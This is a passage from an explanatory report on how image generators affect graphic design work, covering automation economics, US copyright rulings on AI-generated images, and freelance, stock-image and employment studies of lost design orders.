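4. Cheaper design does not create enough new orders to make up the loss.

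If the first three hold for only a quarter of all orders, designers lose that quarter unless new orders replace it. Designers can also lose hours of work on the orders they keep, because they use image generators too.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how this affects the demand for workers. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect), and a smaller share of the value produced goes to labour. But cheaper production can increase demand for the product, and so for the tasks that people still do. New tasks that people do better than machines also create work (the reinstatement effect).

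David Autor, another economist who helped develop this approach, has stressed that automating one task can make the others more valuable when a product needs all of them. If a generator replaces a designer's drawing and produces ten logo ideas in an hour, the designer's judgement about which one suits the client matters more than before. But an illustrator who was paid mainly to draw has less left to sell.

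Suppose a leaflet takes a designer six hours: four and a half on execution, and one and a half on the brief, the concept, revisions and files. If a generator cuts execution to half an hour, the whole order takes two hours. The designer has lost most of a task but kept the client. The effect on designers as a group depends on three quantities:

designer hours = orders × share still given to designers × hours per order

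The first three premises are about the share, and the fourth is about the number of orders.

### What the client wanted to buy

Clients usually want a picture to serve some other purpose. A theatre, for example, commissions a poster to sell tickets, and a generated poster that looks just as good might sell fewer. The theatre may also be paying a designer to ask whether it needs a poster at all, and to deal with the printer when the file doesn't work.

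That is a good objection for the launch of a new season, but a weak one for a blog header or a sign saying that the café closes at four. In those cases an acceptable picture is the whole order. The generated version doesn't even have to be as good as the commissioned one, because a client gains from switching whenever

value of generated design − its cost > value of commissioned design − its cost

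Suppose a commissioned poster costs a small theatre $300 and brings in $500 in extra income, while a generated one costs $20, including staff time, and brings in $350. The generated poster is clearly worse, but it leaves the theatre $330 better off, compared with $200 for the commissioned one. At a theatre ten times the size, the commissioned poster might bring in $5,000 and the generated one $3,500, so the designer would easily be worth the same $300.

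Clients don't need studio quality before they switch from a designer to an image generator. They will probably switch first on small orders, because the lost quality matters less to them than saving the designer's fee. As the generators improve, switching becomes worthwhile on larger orders too.

### Specifying and judging the result

The sample prompt for the Field & Flour bakery already contained a designer's decisions. An owner working alone may not know that gradients can print badly on paper bags, or notice that the logo looks like a rival's.

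However, a general model can generate questions for the owner about the bags and the customers before it produces a design, and it can search the web for competitors. The owner also knows some things better than any designer, such as the shop's telephone number. A professional's taste is not always worth paying for when both options are decent, since the designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues agreed with one another only modestly. Designers are more valuable for spotting faults that the client doesn't know exist.

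Checking and correcting also take time, whoever does them. If each attempt has a chance p of being good enough to keep, and the attempts are independent, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. Using the generator saves time when

writing the prompt + time per attempt / p + full check + correction < time to make the design without it

In the leaflet example, the designer might spend five minutes writing the prompt and one minute waiting for and glancing at each attempt. If one attempt in five is usable, the attempts take another five minutes. With ten minutes of proofreading and ten of correction, the total is 30 minutes, compared with 270 by hand.

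Correction time affects the total far more than the number of attempts does. Even if only one attempt in a hundred were usable, the total would be about two hours. But if the client needs a layered file and the designer has to rebuild the leaflet by hand, correction might take three hours. Execution would then take 3 hours 20 minutes and the whole order 4 hours 50 minutes, a modest saving on six hours.

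The formula also assumes that another attempt might succeed. If the generator keeps drawing the wrong cap on a shampoo bottle, p is close to zero, and the user should stop and paste in a photograph of the real bottle. People who have already spent an hour on prompts may be reluctant to stop.

A client working alone has to compare the cost of their time with the designer's fee, and add the cost of mistakes they miss:

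client's time + chance of a missed mistake × its cost < designer's fee

For example, an owner who values their time at $40 an hour and spends three hours on a leaflet has used $120 worth of time. If there is a 10% chance of missing an error that costs $1,000 to reprint, the expected total is $220, less than a designer's $300 fee. At a 20% chance, the total is $320, and hiring the designer is cheaper, provided the designer would catch the error. An error on a web page that the owner can correct in a minute costs almost nothing to fix. Clients therefore have more reason to keep a designer for packaging and print than for social media.

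### Owning and using the result

The owner of Field & Flour will probably want to stop other businesses from copying the logo. In the United States, copyright begins as soon as someone creates an original work, without registration, but only a human can be the author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this rule to generated material. It concludes that people who use AI to assist their own creative work can still have copyright in the result, and that their own expression remains protected when a work includes generated material. Purely generated material gets no protection, and with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone did not give users enough control to count as authors of the output.

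The U.S. Copyright Office illustrated the problem with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or facial expression, and the system added an incongruous human hand. The agency rejected the argument that repeated prompting makes a difference.

Courts have settled the copyright question only for work to which no person claims a creative contribution. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole author of such a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The appeals court did not rule out copyright for everything made with AI. The National Constitution Center's *Federal court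 rules artificial intelligence machines can't claim copyright authorship* reports that the judges insisted only on a human author. The court did not decide how much that person has to contribute.

A second case, brought by Jason Allen, could answer that question. Allen entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, edited the picture he chose in Photoshop and won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless he disclaimed the generated part. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and reviews several attempts before accepting one, but doesn't become the author, however much effort the directions took. The Office's lawyers also argue that Midjourney followed prompts only loosely. Midjourney's documentation warned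 that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a picture with a cake.

Allen argues that using AI is no different from using a camera, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports. Photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the result. In response, the Copyright Office relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case in which a portrait photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. In its view, Allen made no comparable choices about what appeared in the picture. Allen's case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

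Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have a stronger claim. He gave an AI system his own photograph of a sunset and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it is unclear what he would have to disclaim, since the photograph is his and he chose the style. But a win for either man might only require the agency to look more closely at the facts of each application.

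The newest generators weaken part of the government's argument. Its brief sets aside models released since early 2025 that can edit a picture step by step, whereas Allen could only accept a whole picture or try again. Users of late-2026 systems have much more control, since they can place each element in a box and repaint one corner. The comparison with a commissioned artist still applies, because a painter who follows instructions perfectly is still the author. A client who types one prompt for a logo therefore has a weak claim to authorship on either ground, while one who spends an afternoon arranging and repainting might have a better claim.

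Copyright in generated images may differ abroad. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion, because the user had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings.

For now, a US business that makes its logo from a prompt alone should assume that others can copy it without infringing copyright. The provider's terms of use can't change this, because a provider can only transfer rights that exist. Trademark law provides much of the missing protection, since it covers signs that identify a seller and doesn't require a human author. Field & Flour could still take legal action against another bakery whose use of the logo confuses customers, but it would have little claim against a yoga studio in another state that used the same ear of wheat.

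An owner who also wants copyright can start from an original sketch or pay a designer to rework the generated logo. The copyright then covers only the human's contribution, and the registration application must disclaim the AI-generated material if it is more than trivial. The U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen could probably have registered his picture this way, and that it has registered thousands of works made using AI. A logo of plain lettering and a familiar shape may still be too simple for copyright, even if a person drew all of it.

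Clients also need to know that nobody else owns what is in the image. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to make book covers derived from his work. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the claim for now because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have sued Midjourney itself, and in June the two sides were still disputing what evidence to exchange, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

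An American freelancer normally keeps the copyright until they sign a written transfer, so a client whose contract omits the transfer may not own a commissioned logo either. Exclusive ownership is worth very little for a poster that comes down after two weeks, so the third premise is weakest for logos, mascots and packaging, which a company may use for years. Even for those, a client may pay a designer for a few hours of reworking instead of a full commission.

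### Whether new orders make up the loss

Cheaper design should attract new buyers. Many small businesses have never paid a designer, and some would if a leaflet cost a third as much. Designers might then design more leaflets, spend less time on each, and stay as busy as before. The table shows how many orders that would take, starting from 100 orders of six hours each.

| Scenario | Orders | Share given to designers | Hours per order | Designer hours |
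|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generators | 100 | 100% | 6 | 600 |
| Designers use generators | 100 | 100% | 2 | 200 |
| Orders triple | 300 | 100% | 2 | 600 |
| 40% of orders bypass designers | 100 | 60% | 2 | 120 |
| Orders rise fivefold, 40% bypass designers | 500 | 60% | 2 | 600 |

If designers' time per order falls from six hours to two, the number of orders has to triple to keep their total hours the same. If 40% of orders also bypass designers, the number has to rise fivefold, since 3 / 0.6 = 5.

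Whether orders could grow that much depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. With a constant elasticity e,

new orders / old orders = (old price / new price)^e

If the price falls to a third, in line with the hours, orders triple at a price elasticity of 1 and rise fivefold at about 1.5. If designers cut their fees only by half, because their rent and software cost the same as before, the elasticity must be about 1.6 for orders to triple and about 2.3 for them to rise fivefold.

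Demand is probably not that responsive to price for every kind of design. A bakery needs one logo and won't buy three just because they are cheap. An online shop might well want twenty versions of each product picture, but it can generate most of those without a designer. Demand may therefore grow most for the kinds of design that clients can most easily make themselves.

This makes the fivefold figure look optimistic, because that figure assumes designers get 60% of the new orders as well as of the old ones. If they keep 60 of the original 100 orders but get only 20% of the new ones, there would have to be 1,200 new orders for them to return to 600 hours, bringing the total to thirteen times the original. The billions of images generated each week are evidence that low prices greatly increase demand for images, but not that designers get more work.

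Autor's best-known example of demand offsetting automation is the American bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work from the 1980s, but the number of tellers still rose slightly until 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, where tellers spent more time selling other services. The number of tellers fell later, as customers began to bank by phone. Designers may face both changes at once, because image generators speed up their work and also let clients do without them.

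Hours per order might not fall as far as two, however, because clients who know that changes are quick may ask for more of them, or expect matching web banners with a leaflet. If that brings the average back up to three hours, orders only have to double, or rise by a factor of 3.3 if 40% bypass designers. Measuring how far actual demand has followed any of these scenarios requires data from freelance platforms and stock libraries.

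New tasks could help as well, but they aren't guaranteed to arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 partly to a weaker reinstatement effect from new tasks, along with faster displacement and slower productivity growth. One new task for designers is to choose the colours, lettering and reference pictures that a client's staff then use in every generated notice. A bakery that ordered ten leaflets a year used to buy 60 hours of design. If it now pays for one eight-hour day of this work and generates the leaflets itself, a designer needs seven or eight such bakeries to fill the same 60 hours.

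## Demand for freelance and stock design work

Freelance websites and stock-image libraries show the effect of image generators on demand earlier than most labour statistics do. On a site such as Upwork, a client posts a small job, such as a logo or a set of banners. Freelancers bid for it, and the contract ends when the client accepts the file. If the client generates the next logo instead, they don't post a job.

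Salaried work reacts more slowly, partly because employers can't quickly change an ordinary employment contract, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out.

Freelance sites specialise in the small jobs for which clients are likely to switch to image generators first, so they don't represent all design work. A fall in demand on these sites is an early sign of what may happen elsewhere, but it probably overstates the effect on designers in general so far.

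### Difference-in-differences

Suppose clients posted 1,000 graphic design jobs a week before the first popular image generators came out, and 700 a week a year later. The drop of 30% doesn't prove much, because the whole site may have lost clients. To allow for this, researchers also look at jobs that image generators can't do, such as data entry. If those fell from 500 a week to 430, or by 14%, design would probably have fallen to about 860 without the generators. The actual 700 is 19% below that:

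effect = (700 / 1,000) / (430 / 500) − 1 = 0.70 / 0.86 − 1 ≈ −19%

This method is called difference-in-differences. In practice, researchers use logarithms, which turn the ratio into a subtraction, and fit an equation to thousands of weekly counts:

log(posts) = usual level for this job type and country + level for this week + β × (1 for design jobs after the release, otherwise 0)

The effect is then e^β − 1, so a β of −0.204 means a fall of about 18.5%.

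The method assumes that design and data entry would have changed by the same percentage if nobody had released an image generator. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the release. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but still unproven.

### Fewer posts for design jobs

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied this method to about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large international freelance site, which they don't name. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for, and compared graphic design and 3D modelling with three "manual-intensive" types of work: data entry, audio services and video services. They counted the period after 20 July 2022 as affected, since Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 all opened to the public within a few weeks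 of that date.

Over the following year, posts for image-related work fell by 17% relative to the comparison jobs. The fall was 18.49% for graphic design and 15.57% for 3D modelling. Demirci and colleagues also report the 17% figure in the version published in *Management Science* in 2025.

The real numbers are close to those in the invented example above. In the average country and week, graphic design posts fell by roughly 30% and posts for the comparison jobs by roughly 14%. Nearly half of the drop in design posts was therefore part of a general decline, though a designer on the site would have noticed the whole 30%.

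Demirci and colleagues repeated the estimate with three other methods. The table converts their results into percentages.

| Method | Graphic design | 3D modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Basic difference-in-differences | −18% | −16% |
| Model for counts (negative binomial) | −12% | −12% |
| Method that lets effects vary between groups and over time | −17% | −3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Weighted comparison group (synthetic difference-in-differences) | −16% | −16% |

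All four methods show a clear fall for graphic design, but the result for 3D modelling is less certain. The count model's 12% may be the better estimate because many countries had no audio jobs in a given week. The basic method uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it needs a workaround that can distort percentages for small counts, which the count model avoids.

The main estimate of 17% gives a country with a handful of posts as much weight as the United States. When every post counts equally, a rough calculation shows that design lost only about 1% relative to the comparison jobs. Graphic design rose from 22.2% to 24.3% of the site's posts, partly because writing and programming shrank, while the three comparison types together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. The 17% therefore describes the average country better than the site as a whole, and it is not the share of all design orders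 that went to generators.

### Fewer jobs for each freelancer

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers, rather than job posts, in their analysis of image generators. They compared freelancers who sold design, image editing and art with those in less affected occupations, and excluded writers because ChatGPT might affect them. Their "after" period begins in April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

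The design and image freelancers got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than would be expected from the comparison group. The margin of error on the earnings drop is wide, from about 1.5% to 9%. These figures come from the researchers' October 2024 manuscript. In their Brookings summary of the published paper, the researchers round the two drops to 2% and 5%.

The losses are small in dollars. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $230 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is about $12 a month. Only about a quarter of the freelancers started a job in any given month, and for many of them Upwork can't have been the main source of income.

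The 2.1% probably understates the loss of jobs. Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero. The results approximate percentage changes when people have dozens of jobs a month, but most of these freelancers had none or one. The same analysis also measured the chance of starting at least one job in a month, which avoids this problem. That chance fell by 1.4 percentage points, or about 6% of the sample average of 24%. The earnings figure is also only a rough guide because it used the same transformation.

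An early start date may also have made the estimated effect smaller. April to June 2022 count as affected, but DALL-E 2 was open only to invited users in its first months, so few clients could have used a generator. In Hui and colleagues' month-by-month results, the losses grew over time.

### Why 17% and 2% can both be right

Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs that clients offered, and Hui and colleagues counted the jobs that each remaining freelancer got. If some freelancers leave, demand can fall a lot while those who remain lose little work on average.

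When demand falls and some designers leave, those who remain may lose little work. Suppose clients post 1,000 design jobs and fill a quarter of them, about the lowest rate that Demirci and colleagues observed. If 500 designers share those 250 contracts, each gets 0.50 on average. If posts then fall by 17% to 830 and 75 designers leave, the remaining 425 share about 208 contracts at the same fill rate. Each gets 0.49 on average, only about 2% less than before.

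Hui and colleagues collected the freelancers' profiles in April 2023, so their data omit anyone who had closed an account by then. If the people who lost the most work were also the most likely to leave, the true loss was larger than the estimate.

A drop in job posts doesn't necessarily mean an equally large drop in contracts. A client who posts a vague request for "a cheap logo" and never hires anyone may be the kind who tries Midjourney instead. When that post disappears, designers lose no paid work and save the time they would have spent bidding. The two studies also used different samples, periods and comparison jobs, so their percentages wouldn't match exactly even if they had measured the same thing.

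### Whether good freelancers were safer

Hui and colleagues tested six indicators of quality among image freelancers and found no sign that quality protected them from losing work, and some signs of the opposite. Freelancers with higher past earnings, a higher success rate or a history of jobs that called for more skill lost more work than others. The number of past jobs, a "Top Rated" badge and the hourly rate made no clear difference.

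An image freelancer who had earned about 2.7 times as much as another lost a further 1.1% of jobs and 3.3% of income. But INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that freelancers lost a further 0.5% of jobs and 1.7% of income for each 1% of extra past earnings. Those figures are for writers, and they repeat a mistake in the paper's text. Taken literally, they would mean that a writer who used to earn 60% more than a colleague lost all their income.

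Hui and colleagues suggest several explanations. Cheaper freelancers may have used the generators to improve their own work, while expensive ones didn't cut their prices much. Expensive freelancers may also have done different kinds of jobs. Part of the pattern may simply reflect that freelancers who rarely got work had little work to lose.

Other evidence casts doubt on the claim that top designers lost most. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Lysyakov and Viswanathan of designers on a crowdsourcing site. After image generators arrived, the less successful designers left, while the more capable ones moved to more complex tasks. The Upwork data can't show people who left, so both results could be true. The claim that top designers lost most is a possibility worth testing again, but it is not yet established enough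 to base career decisions on.

### Other explanations for the fall

The most obvious alternative explanation for the slump is the end of the pandemic boom. Many businesses moved online in 2020 and 2021 and needed logos, product pictures and web banners. By the second half of 2022 that rush was over, and higher interest rates had made many start-ups cut spending. Difference-in-differences removes the part of the slump that hit all freelance work equally, but not any additional decline in design compared with data entry.

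Both teams checked whether an existing decline in design work could explain their results. Demirci and colleagues found that design and comparison posts moved roughly together in the year before July 2022, and they found no effect when they tested a false release date. Hui and colleagues compared each freelancer's results with the same months of the previous year, to account for seasonal changes, and still found losses. These checks make a long-running decline in design an unlikely explanation, but they do much less to rule out a downturn in design that happened to start in the summer of 2022.

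The choice of comparison jobs is a bigger problem for the 17% estimate. One of those jobs, video services, grew from 2.9% to 3.6% of all posts. If businesses were moving their advertising budgets from pictures to short videos anyway, the comparison exaggerates the generators' effect. Using the same averages but comparing against data entry alone, graphic design posts fell by about 10%. The analysis also covers only five job types, which makes the usual margins of error unreliable.

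The opposite error occurs when AI also reduces demand in the comparison group, which makes the loss in design look too small. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, may have had this effect on data entry, so Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the months before its release. In that analysis, image-related posts fell by about 13% and graphic design posts by about 15%. The smaller figures are not surprising, because the image generators had also had less time to spread.

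A study of ChatGPT by Teutloff and colleagues provides an outside check. They sorted more than 3 million posts from a freelance site into 116 groups of skills. Most graphic design jobs were in groups that ChatGPT couldn't help with, and the average number of posts in those groups rose by 17% after its release. The researchers used those groups as a comparison and worried that image generators might have hurt the design jobs in them, so they removed every group in which graphic design was an important skill. Their results barely changed.

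That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in design work. A fall of 10% or 20% is still possible, because design made up only some of the 45 groups and the rest would have dominated the average. But the result shows that the general decline on the site Demirci and colleagues studied did not happen on every site. Clients may have moved from one site to another, which would look like lost demand in a count of posts on a single site.

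Work can also leave these sites without disappearing, since a client who likes a designer may hire them directly the next time and avoid the site's fee. Hui and colleagues couldn't see such work, though they cite earlier research suggesting that online and offline hiring don't replace each other much. Direct hiring would explain their results only if designers began leaving with their clients more often than other freelancers did just as the generators appeared, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

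Designers very likely lost some small jobs in 2022 and 2023, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Most of the estimates are consistent with a fall of about 10% to 20% in graphic design posts. The count of all posts on one site suggests the fall could have been much smaller.

### A stock library that admitted generated images

Stock libraries sell ready-made pictures. A journalist who needs a photograph of a woman filling up a car can license one within minutes, and the photographer gets a share of the fee. Image generators could reduce that income, because buyers can make the picture themselves or license a generated one from somebody else.

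*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied the second possibility at one of the largest stock libraries, which has almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the library announced that sellers could offer generated images if they labelled them. Pictures that show real brands or illustrate news had to be conventional images.

This exception provides an unusually good comparison group, because brand and non-brand images shared the same website, the same prices and many of the same customers. A search for "tennis ball" could now bring up generated pictures, while a search for "Starbucks" brought up mostly conventional ones. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them for brands, and compared how the results for brand and non-brand searches changed.

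Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newest estimates, which are considerably larger than the ones from 2025 for total sales.

| Change relative to the comparison group | All images | Conventional images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Sales of stock images rose overall but fell for suppliers of conventional images. For every 100 conventional images that buyers used to license each month under a given search term, they licensed about 72 conventional and 110 generated images after generated images entered the market. The number of new images grew faster than sales, so the average image became less likely to sell.

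The library charged the same for every image before and after, so prices can't explain the growth in sales. Buyers apparently found more pictures they wanted. The generated images created new demand, which could in principle make up for lost orders. But that demand went to the generated images, and conventional sales fell by more than a quarter.

A seller's income follows sales closely on this site. If a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, the seller gets about $1 for each image the customer uses. A photographer who sold 300 pictures a month and lost 28% of those sales would earn $216 instead of $300, unless they started selling generated images too. The data only show whether a picture had ever sold, not how often. If the most popular photographs kept selling, total income from conventional images may have fallen by less than 28%.

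The 29% fall in conventional sellers may include artists who switched to generators and stayed. Goldberg and Lam measured image quality by training a program on earlier sales to predict which pictures buyers would choose. In the newest version, the quality of conventional images rose by 2%, which suggests that the sellers who stopped making them were weaker on average. The quality of all new images rose by 10%.

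The effect also depended on the subject. In the 2025 version, the number of conventional sellers fell by about 24% for subjects without people and about 20% for subjects with people. The library requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule gives photographers who work with real models a way to stand out.

In 2025 Goldberg and Lam found that generated images made the selection of images slightly more varied. They are more sceptical in the newest version of their paper, where they report that generated images are heavily concentrated among similar kinds of picture, which may limit their value to buyers. They also report that conventional artists have moved into niches.

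Even this comparison could exaggerate the loss, because photographers who stopped photographing tennis balls might have switched to branded shop fronts, which would enlarge the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with comparison groups whose pictures were less similar to the affected ones, and got largely the same results.

The timing is harder to explain, because new conventional images were already down by about 14%, and their sales by about 13%, in the six months after the announcement, before the library put the policy into practice. Artists may have left in anticipation of the policy. But buyers may also have started that winter to generate their own images of generic subjects such as tennis balls, which are easier to generate than a real Starbucks. In that case, the generators caused part of the loss, and it would have happened even if the library had banned generated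 images.

### Illustrators and their audiences

Many illustrators build an audience with free pictures before they sell anything. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga art, around the launch of a well-known image generator. They focused on the majority of established artists, who didn't adopt AI as a main tool.

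Illustrators on Pixiv posted significantly less after the launch. Viewers also bookmarked their work less, and many illustrators later turn that attention into commissions. The decline was steeper for illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as Pokémon. This comparison is persuasive because a general loss of interest in Pixiv would have affected artists regardless of which characters they drew. Illustrators who faced more competition from AI also drew a wider range of characters and avoided the tags that AI users favoured.

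Comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that comics need a consistent style across many connected pictures, which the generator couldn't provide. Comic artists have probably become less protected since, because the systems of 2026 can keep a character the same across several images.

The study uses Pixiv posts rather than paid orders, so it can't show how much income anyone lost. But it suggests that counting commissions would miss part of the harm, because illustrators who lose their audience may later lose clients.

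### What is known about 2025 and 2026

The freelance studies all measure the effects of generators from 2022 and 2023. The stock study's estimates are new, but they concern a policy from December 2022. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate of how demand for freelance design changed in 2025 or 2026.

Most of the recent material comes from companies and trade bodies. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that clients expect some work faster, and that acceptable but unremarkable AI work is taking over smaller projects such as social media posts. This fits the expectation that clients switch to AI first for small orders. However, Adobe sells both image generators and software for designers, and its findings are practitioners' descriptions rather than counts of orders.

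*The Silent Collapse*, an article on the website of CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, estimates photography's potential loss at $232 million to $698 million a year worldwide. That range comes from assuming that generators replace 5% to 15% of the demand for stock images, not from measured losses, and the article acknowledges that figures for photography are scarce.

Sales at stock libraries are also becoming a poorer measure of demand, because customers can now generate images on the same sites. For example, the total that Black Forest Labs reported for Envato doesn't separate generated images that replaced the purchase of a licence from those that nobody would have paid for.

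The generators' progress since 2023 makes larger losses likely, at least for the small jobs that were already disappearing. In 2022, a client who wanted a poster with a date on it still needed somebody to add the lettering, which is usually unnecessary in 2026. But researchers can't simply scale up the old estimates, because the clients who found it easiest to switch may have done so in the first year, and designers who work faster and charge less may have won some orders back. Freelance sites could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing monthly figures for design posts, contracts and average fees since 2021.

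## Employment in design jobs and how much of the change is due to AI

In September 2026 the data journalist Joseph Politano counted more than 200,000 lost jobs in US creative industries. Two days later the news site Futurism reported the figure under the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). Politano hadn't blamed AI for all the losses, and most of them were in film and publishing.

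The headline combines three claims: that creative industries have lost jobs, that designers have lost jobs, and that image generators or other AI caused the loss. Official statistics strongly support the first claim, but they show only a small fall in the number of graphic designers up to 2024 and provide almost no evidence about its cause.

### Losses in film, publishing and design

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, used US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that show 200,000 jobs lost over four years, about 50,000 of them in the final year. Politano found similarly long and heavy losses only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, and there is no general recession now.

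Film and sound recording lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the sector's total, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. The other subsectors, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, lost the remaining few tens of thousands. Film and sound recording was still shrinking this summer and lost 3,600 jobs in June alone, as Manfredi (2026) reported in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*.

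Politano describes the recent downturn in graphic design as unusual after calmer years. But an industry count includes everyone who works for a design firm, such as its bookkeeper, and excludes designers who work for other kinds of business, such as a supermarket chain. Only about 38% of graphic designers work in professional, scientific and technical services, the broad sector that includes design firms and advertising agencies, according to *Graphic Designers* on the directory TradeColleges.org. Another 18% work in manufacturing.

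Politano's main evidence for AI's influence is that every digital subsector is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. But the pandemic could have produced the same pattern. Theatres and concert halls closed in 2020 and then had to rehire, while streaming and online media expanded when people were stuck at home and later shrank. Politano also warns that proving how many jobs AI has eliminated is extremely difficult, partly because media companies are secretive about using it.

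### Counts and projections for designers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts graphic designers wherever they work and projects how many there will be in ten years. The table compares two editions of these projections, which appear next to state figures in O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends* and *Wisconsin Employment Trends*.

| Edition | Graphic designers at the start | Projected at the end | Growth | Openings per year |
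|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 270,900 | 279,800 | 3% | 22,800 |
| 2024–34 | 265,900 | 271,500 | 2% | 20,000 |

The United States had 5,000 fewer graphic designers in 2024 than in 2022, a fall of 1.8%. If the number had grown in equal yearly steps towards the earlier projection, it would have reached about 272,700 in 2024, and the actual number was 2.5% lower. That gap combines any effect of AI with all other causes, and it is small enough that survey errors could explain part of it. Only about 560 of the 20,000 projected openings a year would be new jobs, and the rest would replace people who leave the occupation.

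These totals include self-employed designers, who make up about 18% of the occupation according to Firsthand's *Digital Designers*. The agency's survey of employers excludes them, which probably explains why the TradeColleges.org page gives the national total as 265,900 in one place and 214,260 in another. Comparing an older figure that includes self-employed designers with a newer one that excludes them would show a large drop in employment that didn't happen.

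*Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?*, published by Nossi, a college that teaches design, cites projected growth of 7% from 2024 to 2034 for web developers and digital designers. The agency counts these jobs separately from graphic design, so a graphic designer who moves into app design shifts from a shrinking category to a growing one while still working as a designer.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes these projections by extending past relationships into the future, and it adjusts them for a new technology only when it has convincing evidence, as it explains in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. For 2024 to 2034, it adjusted for AI in its projections for actors, radio announcers and technical writers, among others, but not for graphic designers. The 2% growth rate is therefore based mostly on the assumption that old trends will continue, and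 none of these projections is a forecast of how AI will affect designers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has made larger adjustments when the outcome was clearer. In the early 2000s, it changed its models to show falling demand for photographic process workers, because digital cameras were already replacing film.

In *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics is slightly more pessimistic about design than in the previous edition. It projects that total US employment will grow by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, and warns that generative AI "may limit demand for some jobs" in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media.

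Figures for other countries have similar limits. The Dais' *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Canada's creative sector at roughly 690,000 workers and $65 billion of GDP, and describes significant risks to employment and pay from generative AI. But the sector includes media, marketing and heritage workers as well as designers, and a total for one point in time can't show whether employment is rising or falling.

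### California's 114,000 lost jobs

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) is a detailed attempt to separate the effect of AI from the other causes. Patrick Adler and Taner Osman conducted the research for the college, an art and design school in Los Angeles. The college has some interest in a reassuring answer because it trains people for creative careers, but the report discloses enough about its methods for readers to judge them.

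California's creative economy shrank from 848,000 jobs in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025, a loss of about 13%, which Adler and Osman round up to 14%. Traditional media lost 33.8% of its jobs, and film, television and sound lost 29.6%. Adler and Osman conclude that AI is not responsible, based on a breakdown of the losses, a comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI, and interviews.

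The breakdown uses a method called shift-share analysis, which splits the change in an industry's jobs into three parts:

national effect = starting jobs × US growth

industry effect = starting jobs × (industry's US growth − US growth)

regional effect = starting jobs × (industry's California growth − industry's US growth)

Suppose an industry has 100,000 jobs in California. Total US employment then grows by 3%, while the industry shrinks by 5% across the country and by 12% in California. The national effect is +3,000 jobs, the industry effect is −8,000 and the regional effect is −7,000. The three effects add up to the actual loss of 12,000 jobs.

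In the real data, the regional effect accounted for 57,000 of the lost jobs, exactly half. By contrast, California's earlier gains of 18,000 creative jobs from 2017 to 2019 and 68,000 from 2020 to late 2022 mainly followed national and industry trends.

Adler and Osman attribute the regional loss to high costs and to the state's dependence on troubled industries. Prices in California are about 11% above the US average, and housing costs are more than 50% above it. Streaming companies had also spent more on new programmes than subscription revenue could cover. When they cut their budgets, California lost the most because it makes a large share of expensive film and television.

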